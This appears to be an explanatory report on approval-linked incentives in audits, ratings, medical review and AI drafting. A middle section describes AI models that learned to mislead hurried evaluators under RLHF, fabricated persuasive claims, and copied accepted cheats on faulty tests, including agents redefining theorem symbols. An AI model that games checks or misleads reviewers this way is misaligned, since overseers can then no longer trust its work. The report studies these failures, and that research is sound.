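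Research on which drugs advance is consistent with both halves of that example but doesn't test either directly. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) compared the cancer drugs of young biotech firms with those of mature companies. The young firms were more likely to move a drug from the first stage of human trials to the second, but their drugs did worse in the second stage. Guedj and Scharfstein suspected that managers with only one promising drug were reluctant to abandon it. Patricia Danzon, Sean Nicholson and Nuno Sousa Pereira (2005) found that drugs developed in alliances did better in second- and third-stage trials, especially when the partner was large. Alliances commonly use milestone payments, but a large partner also brings experience and chooses which drugs to license, so the payments may explain little of the better results.

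There is less evidence about safety. Congress introduced application fees in 1992 and tied them to deadlines for FDA decisions. The best-known study, by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff found errors in the data, and the researchers published corrected figures that still showed the pattern. The finding suggests that applicants' money can affect a review by hurrying it, even when the fee doesn't depend on the decision. The study can't show whether drugs with large payments tied to approval are less safe, and that question seems to be open.

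### Success fees for AI-written submissions

It is unclear whether firms that use AI to prepare drug or device submissions charge fees that depend on clearance. Such fees would probably make little difference to new drugs, because trials cost far more than the paperwork and a company must pay for the trials before it knows their results.

Medical devices are a more likely market. Most devices that need FDA review go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most of these submissions contain no clinical trial, so documents and laboratory tests make up much more of the cost. The FDA also charges about $26,000 for a standard 510(k) review in fiscal 2026, and a hopeless submission would lose that fee even if AI drafting were free. But the client would usually bear the loss, so a supplier with nothing of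 its own at stake could still recommend filing.

### When the applicant picks the reviewer

In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies certify most higher-risk medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify the quality system behind its breast implants, and for years filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said the manufacturer had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong.

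A government inspector who looked only at paperwork might also have missed the silicone, so we can't tell from the scandal how much the choice of reviewer mattered. But letting applicants choose their reviewer does give lenient reviewers an advantage. Suppose an auditor charges $1,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five more years. If an unfavorable report would send the client elsewhere, it costs the auditor $5,000 in future fees. The contract doesn't tie payment to approval, since the auditor collects this year's fee either way, but the future fees in effect depend on it.

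### The Gujarat audit experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested what happens without that pressure. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Plants had always hired and paid the auditors themselves.

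The researchers worked with the board for two years and randomly divided 473 plants between the usual system and a new one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of real testing |
| Repeat checks | None that the auditor expected | Independent staff measured a random fifth of the readings again |
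| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay for accurate readings, in the second year |

The repeat checks took place soon after the auditor's visit, at the same chimney or outlet. The researchers also arranged checks at some plants under the usual system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions.

Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust), when 59% did. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, they passed at least 88% of violators (52 of every 59). Their readings also clustered just below the limit. Honest mistakes would have scattered on both sides of it, so the auditors must have known roughly what number was wanted.

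The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported much more truthfully on the plants that the researchers assigned to them. This rules out lack of skill or poor equipment as the main explanation for the false reports.

Plants under the new system then polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the end of the experiment. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. This finding matters most for quality, because it shows that more honest reviews gave bad plants a reason to improve as well as distinguishing them from good ones.

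The experiment changed everything in the table at once, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if auditors had still been paid too little to do the tests, and repeat checks might have worked nearly as well if plants had still chosen their auditors. The reform also relied on a regulator that would act on unfavorable audit reports. Gujarat began assigning environmental auditors at random across the state in 2015.

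### Credit ratings and rating shopping

The company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Rating shopping means asking several agencies what rating they would give and hiring the one that offers the highest. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make errors independently, and each has a 30% chance of giving a mediocre bond a top rating. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Investors who see only the rating the issuer bought will think better of the bond than the three opinions together would justify.

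A second possibility is that agencies lower their standards to win business. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yuehua Tang (2013) tried to distinguish between the two explanations using complex securities from before the 2008 financial crisis. Securities with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one, the opposite of what shopping alone would predict. The agencies also seem to have gone beyond what their own models supported when a competitor's were more generous, so a second opinion added little protection when both agencies wanted the same client.

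The cleanest estimate of how issuer payment affects ratings comes from the 1970s. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once both agencies did, the gap disappeared because Standard & Poor's ratings had risen.

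The rise was concentrated in bonds that promised the agency large fees and in bonds with weaker credit, whose issuers had the most to gain from a generous rating. Comparing the agencies' ratings of the same bond rules out most differences between bonds as an explanation. Some other change at Standard & Poor's in 1974 could explain the rise, but only if it mainly affected the high-fee or weaker-credit bonds.

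Having investors pay for ratings again would also create problems, because large investors have their own preferences about ratings. A fund that already owns a bond, for example, won't want it downgraded.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a US company that sells AI software to help businesses pass security audits. Two MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, dropped out to found it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its best-known product prepares clients for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data. Big companies often require this report before buying software from a small supplier.

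In March 2026, an anonymous client accused Delve of faking much of this work. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the platform came with prewritten minutes for board meetings that never happened, three invented security incidents and the same ten risks for every client's risk assessment. A public page listed the client's security measures before the client had done anything. Delve allegedly also wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, which the audit firms then signed without a real review. More than 99% of Delve's clients had supposedly gone through one of two audit firms in the previous six months.

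In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied the allegations. It said that only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports, after testing the client's security themselves, and that clients can pick their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. According to Delve, the minutes and policies were templates for clients to correct, like those other compliance platforms supply, and similar wording across reports is normal because the standards are the same for everyone.

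The strongest evidence against Delve is a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of client reports. According to the analysis summarized in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including grammatical errors. In all 259 reports of the more demanding type, which covers how security measures worked over months, the auditor's conclusion had the same wording, with the same word missing.

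Standard wording would explain much of the similarity between the reports, and a shared typo shows only that they came from the same template. An auditor could test a company properly and still use a flawed template. The more serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before the observation period had ended. Delve itself says that customers receive a draft report before the auditors test anything. This makes it harder to dismiss the concern that conclusions came before testing, though a draft need not contain conclusions.

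In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologized to customers and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits to all active customers and halted any automation that affected the auditors' work. Kaushik also claimed that the accuser was an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretenses and stolen its data, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context.

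Even in that version, someone took an audit-tracking spreadsheet from Delve, so the leak itself seems to be genuine. The spreadsheet could be accurate even though it was stolen. But the repairs don't prove the allegations, since a company losing its customers' trust might offer free audits even if the allegations were false.

The startup accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, The Tech reported in April. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which sets the standards for SOC reports, says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice doesn't name the vendor or give any result. None of these developments settles whether Delve fabricated evidence or whether the auditors skipped their tests.

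### Why the auditors might have gone along

Delve's fees apparently didn't depend on a clean report, since its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud marketplace, describes them as non-refundable. If the allegations are true, a supplier can cause the failure they describe without a pay-on-approval contract, as long as it controls where the reviewer's next client comes from.

If an audit firm gets 200 clients a year through one software vendor and charges each, say, $2,000, then $400,000 of its annual income depends on that vendor's goodwill, whereas a Gujarat auditor who upset a plant lost only one client. In February, the month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) described vendors building networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and quoted an auditor who had seen reports that were identical apart from the client's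 logo. Most of the critics in that article work for firms that compete with the fast, cheap ones, but the incentive they describe is real.

The client may not object to inaccuracies. DeepDelver's company noticed that its new security policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway, because nobody had a week to rewrite them. It had also negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour security test included. Even if everything else was free, that is only $30 an hour for the security test. The company had some reason to doubt what it was buying at that price, but it wanted a report that would let it close sales. Its customers had the most to lose from a false report, and they had no part in choosing Delve or the auditor.

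The accountants' institute has since told its members which arrangements to avoid. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists heavy reliance on one vendor for referrals, deadlines set by the vendor, and packages in which the vendor fixes the audit fee. It also warns that promising a "100% pass rate" may break the rules on advertising. DeepDelver says Delve told its company that no client had ever failed an audit. Such a record could mean that a vendor prepares its clients well or that it uses lenient auditors, and a client can't tell which.

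The institute is also changing how accountants check one another's work. A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file can't tell whether a firm gives every client the same report, so in May 2026 the institute advised reviewers who see warning signs to compare several files, often about five. They look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). This should catch crude copying, but a firm could use AI to reword each report and pass the comparison without doing any more testing. At some point, a reviewer has to check the client's systems for the evidence.

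### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A reviewer's pay can also favor rejection. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatment without requiring prior approval. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain procedures that Medicare considers prone to overuse or fraud. A licensed clinician must sign off on every denial, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare’s AI Pilot Proves Approvals Are Easy. Payments Are Hard* (2026).

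The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the program, pays each company a percentage of the spending its reviews prevent and adjusts the amount for quality and speed. The percentage is reportedly between 10% and 20%.

At 15%, the company earns $1,500 for refusing a $10,000 procedure if the refusal stands, and nothing for approving it. If a clinician paid $200 an hour takes 15 minutes to sign off, the sign-off costs $50. Refusing would then earn the company an average of $250 even if four out of five refusals were later reversed (0.2 × $1,500 − $50 = $250). The quality adjustment and the risk of losing the contract are meant to counter this incentive. How well they do so depends on whether the quality measures detect wrongful refusals that nobody contests.

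PYMNTS reported that in Texas, where Cohere Health does the screening, about 62% of requests were approved on the first submission and 84% after a physician's review. Of every 38 requests held back at first, then, physicians approved most, 22. That may mean that the first screening was too harsh, or that doctors had left out paperwork they later supplied. The figures don't show whether the other 16 patients needed the procedure.

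A patient denied necessary treatment has a strong reason to object, unlike a visa applicant whose weak petition succeeds, but few patients do. KFF, a health policy research group, examined Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, whose insurers have long required prior approval for treatment and keep much of what they don't spend. In 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denials, and insurers reversed about 82% of the appealed denials. People probably appeal the denials that look most mistaken, so the others were probably wrong less often. But even if only one in ten of the others was wrong, there would be about as many wrong denials that nobody appealed as there were reversals.

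For WISeR, someone would have to give independent doctors a random sample of approved and refused requests, without telling them what the company decided or basing their pay on the result. The sample has to include approved requests because a company could also protect its quality score by approving treatment that patients don't need.

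## How AI systems trained on human approval learn to persuade

A supplier that can neither choose nor pay the reviewer can still study the reviewer's past decisions. With AI, it can use a record of approvals and denials to build a system that writes or selects whatever looks most likely to pass. It can do this without changing the AI model, by adjusting the instructions, the template or how it chooses among drafts. A developer can also train the model itself on human ratings, which makes it more likely to write what people approve. Either method can mislead the reviewer even if nobody involved intends it.

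### Tuning drafts to past decisions

Suppose an immigration firm has kept 2,000 petitions and the government's decision on each. Its software might find that petitions succeed more often when they include a letter from an expert who has never worked with the applicant. The firm could then ask every client for such a letter, which would improve the files. The software might also find that petitions succeed more often when they call the applicant's work "groundbreaking", and the firm could put that word in every draft. A lawyer, if asked, could easily tell these two findings apart, but software that has only the petitions and decisions to work from could not. Manifest OS's planned tool for attorneys could lead to either kind of change.

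The record of approvals also counts every false approval as a success, so a firm that learns from it will copy the work that was wrongly approved along with the rest.

### Choosing among many drafts

Because AI drafts cost little to produce, a supplier can also have AI write 100 versions of the same submission, use a second model to predict each version's chance of approval, and send the one with the highest predicted chance.

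Predictions contain errors, and picking the highest prediction selects for those errors as well as for merit. Suppose each draft's predicted score is its true merit plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. If m is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of merit among the drafts and e is that of the errors, the real share of the top draft's lead is, on average,

m²/(m² + e²)

With errors of 5 points, the results are as follows:

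| Typical difference in merit between drafts | Drafts written | Top draft's lead in predicted score | Its lead in merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| 5 points | 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| 2 points | 10 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 points | 100 | 13.5 | 1.9 |

The last two rows are probably closer to a visa petition, since every draft of a petition describes the same career and writing more drafts can't add an award. Programs and patent claims can vary much more between drafts, so choosing among them helps more.

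The harm depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model that predicts approval. If not, the supplier has submitted a fairly ordinary draft and overestimated its chances. But a model trained on this reviewer's decisions has probably learned the reviewer's weaknesses too, and then its errors help the draft win approval. Even a perfect prediction of the decision would combine the draft's merit with everything else that sways the reviewer.

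*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of selection on real people. Across three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, AI models tried to change people's minds about political issues. In some conversations, a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, compared at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would persuade most. With two open Llama models, this selection moved opinions a further 2.3 percentage points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

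The same method made commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. Their candidate replies may have been more alike, which would have left less to choose from.

The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models, or trained them further, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This produced no detectable gain in persuasiveness, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. The loss of accuracy in this experiment came from selecting for predicted persuasiveness, so a supplier that trains a model on its approved petitions won't necessarily make the model less truthful.

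The models seem to have lost accuracy as a by-product of saying more. They persuaded best when they filled a conversation with factual claims, and when told to do this, the most persuasive models also got more of their claims wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

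These figures can't be applied to a patent examiner, because political opinions have no right answer and a survey participant has no duty to check anything. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found AI more persuasive than elite debaters, four of them world champions.

### How training on human ratings works

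Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds the preference for approval into the model itself. A typical version has four steps:

1. A developer takes a model that can already write and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers.
2. The model answers many questions, and people rate the answers or choose the better of two.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments.
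4. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In step 3, the reward model usually gives each answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A one-point lead means a 73% chance and a two-point lead an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people actually made.

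People take no part in the fourth step, because asking them about every answer would cost too much. The model therefore learns to satisfy a prediction of what people will approve, and their approval is itself only a guide to what is correct. Either mismatch allows reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) offers a clear example. Nobody can tell an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced without checking, which is expensive.

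A supplier could use approvals and denials as the ratings in step 2, but they would be poor ratings because each arrives late and is a single yes or no for a whole file.

### Hurried evaluators and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on human approval affected people's ability to catch errors. They used small models that are now several generations old.

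In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to look for mistakes.

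Wen and colleagues designed the training score for programming to imitate a hurried reviewer. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of the same kind of task and another trained on the public's general preferences among chatbot answers.

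Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the models were right. The false-approval rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose in all three cases:

| Task and source of the training score | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
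| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model produced more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model produced tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but evaluators easily rejected it because its layout made the mistake obvious.

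Later work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF does this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can raise its score only by sounding convincing, because it can't learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the experiment, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

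Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested this fix on only one of the three cases, the reading task with general preferences, and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found shortened problems in the programming task but did not retrain that model. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

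The original human results are still useful because the evaluators had the full passage. They show how hurried people cope with a model that has learned to argue without learning the facts, but not how often normal training produces such a model. A supplier tuning its own system would recreate the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found if it based its score on the cover letter and the decision, without the underlying evidence. In the cost model's terms, quality would add nothing to that score, so only persuasion could raise it.

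### Training on simulated customers

A supplier could also replace slow human decisions with a simulated audience, as El and Zou (2025) did in *Moloch's Bargain*. They told two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. An AI model playing 20 different people chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then fine-tuned each writing model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments about why they won.

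The next table gives the results for the version with comments. The researchers used another AI model to look for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages, and they checked its judgments against people's.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
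| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the table's six rows. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. But the increases in misleading sales pitches were small. El and Zou report a 14% rise in misrepresentation for Llama, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300.

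The link between winning and misleading is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Nobody has explained why Llama's posts improved in both respects.

People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what the model learned from a simulated audience carried over to humans. That makes the method attractive to a supplier that receives few decisions from human evaluators. The test doesn't show whether the misleading claims influenced people's preference.

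### When agents see a cheat accepted

AI systems can learn from accepted work by reading it, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The rules forbade writing code to fit the faulty test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the problem.

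In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. These agents used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with the same training in both conditions.

Some agents cheated without any example to copy. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. The sentence only stated the condition for acceptance, much as a contract states the condition for a fee.

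Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, but the record also showed them the only code that passed, which it does even when the cheat is rejected.

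The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a shared library that stored every mathematical proof an automatic checker accepted, including some fraudulent ones. One agent had found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven statement trivially true without changing its text. Other agents searching the library for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. A supplier that lets AI agents browse its approved files would create a similar risk, because one false approval could serve as a model for many later submissions.

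In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting a new conversation for each client might help, as long as the agent doesn't get the old files.

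The models also differed widely. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could never pass. The results are therefore better evidence of how an AI system would handle a task it can't pass honestly than of how it would handle an ordinary one. A program that decides which work passes is also easier to fool in a known way than a person is.

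### When the score follows the truth

These are all laboratory results, and none tests a commercial contract that pays on approval. Outside the laboratory, a patent examiner has about 19 hours for an application, rather than three minutes for a passage, and a lawyer who invents evidence can lose the right to practice.

Current AI models also do much expert work correctly, even though training on human ratings has been a standard part of building them. In Anthropic's November scan of curl's code, 91% of the reported flaws were real problems, though mostly minor. A supplier with a model like that may find it easiest to win more approvals by doing the work better. Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment suggests the same, since their model improved its score by getting more answers right once it was able to.

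Wen and colleagues tried rewarding the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for passing every test, instead of using a reward that imitated human approval. Correctness improved, and the false-approval rate rose much less than it had under the original training. But human approval rose only slightly, and in some cases fell. The reading model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, so evaluators often said they were unsure even when it was right. A supplier paid for passing human evaluation might therefore prefer a model trained with the original reward.

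Many kinds of work have no answer key. For these, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *RLHS* asking for ratings later. Their chatbots gave shopping advice to customers who couldn't see a product's features, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. They trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated result of the purchase. A rating at the end of the conversation depends on what the customer expects from the purchase, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Showing the result first removes most of the benefit of exaggerating.

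The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people and scored each purchase from −1, for a product that didn't meet the customer's needs, to 1, for the cheapest one that did.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customer's rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
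| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The models were small, and another AI model stood in for the human evaluator during training. A shopper also learns quickly whether a television has the right screen, whereas a patent's weakness may take years to discover. Still, customers rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a company paid according to those ratings would have had no financial reason to pick the one that gave better advice.

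## How reviewers respond when polished work is cheap

Reviewers also learn from experience. An employer who keeps hiring people for their excellent cover letters and getting mediocre work will eventually stop trusting cover letters. The employer's loss then depends on what a good letter used to reveal about the applicant.

### Why effort used to be informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a difficult act can reveal something about the person who does it, even if the act is useless to anyone else. This works when good applicants find the act easier than weak ones do.

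Suppose a tailored proposal raises a freelancer's expected earnings from a job by $60. A good web designer sees at once how to do the job and writes the proposal in an hour, while a weak designer needs three hours to write a plausible one. If both value an hour at $30, the proposal costs the good designer $30 and the weak one $90, so only the good one writes it. The employer can then pick out good designers without knowing anything about web design. If AI cuts both costs to $1, both designers send a tailored proposal and the employer can't tell them apart.

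Expensive drug trials deter companies with bad drugs because those companies expect to fail. In Spence's account, weak applicants stay out because applying takes them more money or effort. AI weakens both kinds of deterrent by reducing the money and effort needed for drafting.

### Job proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert tested whether written proposals had worked as Spence described. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. They used an AI model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it.

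Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and freelancers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After the tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

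Galdin and Silbert then used the older data to simulate a market without written proposals, in which freelancers compete only on price and their visible record. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they did badly when competition depended more on price. Average wages fell by 5%, which more than made up for the less able workers, so employers as a group gained slightly (less than 1%). The simulation is an extreme case, since an AI-assisted proposal may still contain some useful information.

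Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same site actually did. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for them. The researchers examined 5.8 million bids over eight months and measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. The tool gave the most help to people whose earlier letters had been the least tailored.

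After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback (a private conversation that an employer starts with a bidder) weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others. Freelancers who still spent an hour on a letter therefore benefited less from the effort. Employers gave more weight to the site's reputation score, which is based on past reviews, and its link with callbacks grew by 22%. That favors established freelancers over newcomers, even skilled ones.

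Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages. This doesn't rule out the losses in the simulation, since eight months is a short time and the totals don't show who got the work. Whether those losses occur depends heavily on whether reputation can replace the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that freelancers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in their ability. If that is right, employers have moved to a measure that is hard to fake but only weakly related to ability.

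Most freelancers sent the AI's letter with little or no editing, but extra effort still seems to help. When the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted bids. But freelancers may have edited more when a job suited them, which could also have raised their chances.

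### Writing help that makes applicants easier to judge

An experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton on a similar labor market had a more encouraging result. Cui and colleagues note that writing help improved workers' chances of finding work without making employers less satisfied. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) attribute the improvement to clearer resumes. The help improved people's own text rather than generating a letter for them.

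The results are compatible because reviewers use the two kinds of writing differently. A resume mostly lists facts, and an employer who can read them easily makes a better choice. In the effort model's terms, clearer writing makes quality count for more. A tailored proposal also contains facts, but part of its value was that somebody had taken the trouble to write it. Polished writing that takes little effort to produce therefore helps reviewers who need the content but hurts those who were relying on it as evidence of effort.

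In a visa petition, a clear account of who uses an applicant's invention helps the officer no matter who writes it. A detailed recommendation letter also used to suggest that a busy expert thought the applicant was worth an hour's work. If a law firm's software drafts the letter and the expert only signs it, the officer can no longer infer that. But lawyers drafted letters for experts to sign long before AI, so a detailed letter may never have been a strong signal.

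### When skill at manipulation varies

Qian and Yu's theory, from October 2026, asks what an employer should do as AI makes applications easier to inflate. The employer has a fixed number of places and can see each applicant's record. It can also ask for a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment, about qualities that the record doesn't show. An applicant whose hidden quality is x can report x for free. Reporting a higher number, r, costs

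c((r − x)/θ)

where θ is the applicant's skill at manipulation and c is a cost that rises more and more steeply. A place is worth 1 to everyone, so nobody spends more than 1 to get it. If c squares the number in brackets, an applicant will go as high as x + θ for a certain place.

Suppose good applicants have a hidden quality of 70 and weak ones 50. If everyone's skill at manipulation is 30, good applicants can score up to 100 and weak ones up to 80, so a bar of 90 separates them. If AI raises everyone's skill to 300, the maximum scores become 370 and 350, and the employer only has to raise the bar to 360 to separate them again.

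The trouble starts when skill varies. In the next table, applicants' skill is spread evenly between zero and the maximum.

| Highest skill at manipulation | Bar | Good applicants who clear it | Weak applicants who clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Just above 80 | 67% | None |
| 300 | Just above 350 | 7% | None |
| 300 | 200 | 57% | 50% |

When the spread is wide, the employer must either reject nearly all good applicants or admit weak ones almost as often as good ones. Qian and Yu prove that no rule avoids this problem, even one that admits applicants by a lottery whose odds depend on their reports. As the spread grows, the benefit of asking for reports shrinks toward zero, and the best rule comes close to ranking applicants by their records alone. Frankel and Kartik had reached a similar conclusion, but only for rules that give a gameable score a fixed weight.

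A two-track process captures most of the small benefit that reports can still provide. The employer admits people with strong records directly, without asking them to submit anything. Some people with weaker records can submit a report, which has to meet a very high threshold, like the one just above 350. Few people get in this way, but they can be better than those they displace from the bottom of the first track.

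The second track still shuts out good applicants who are poor at manipulation. The theory also assumes that, among people with the same record, skill at manipulation is unrelated to hidden quality. If the best programmers were also the best at using AI, a polished report would still be a sign of quality. USCIS doesn't have a fixed number of petitions to approve, so only part of the theory applies to visas.

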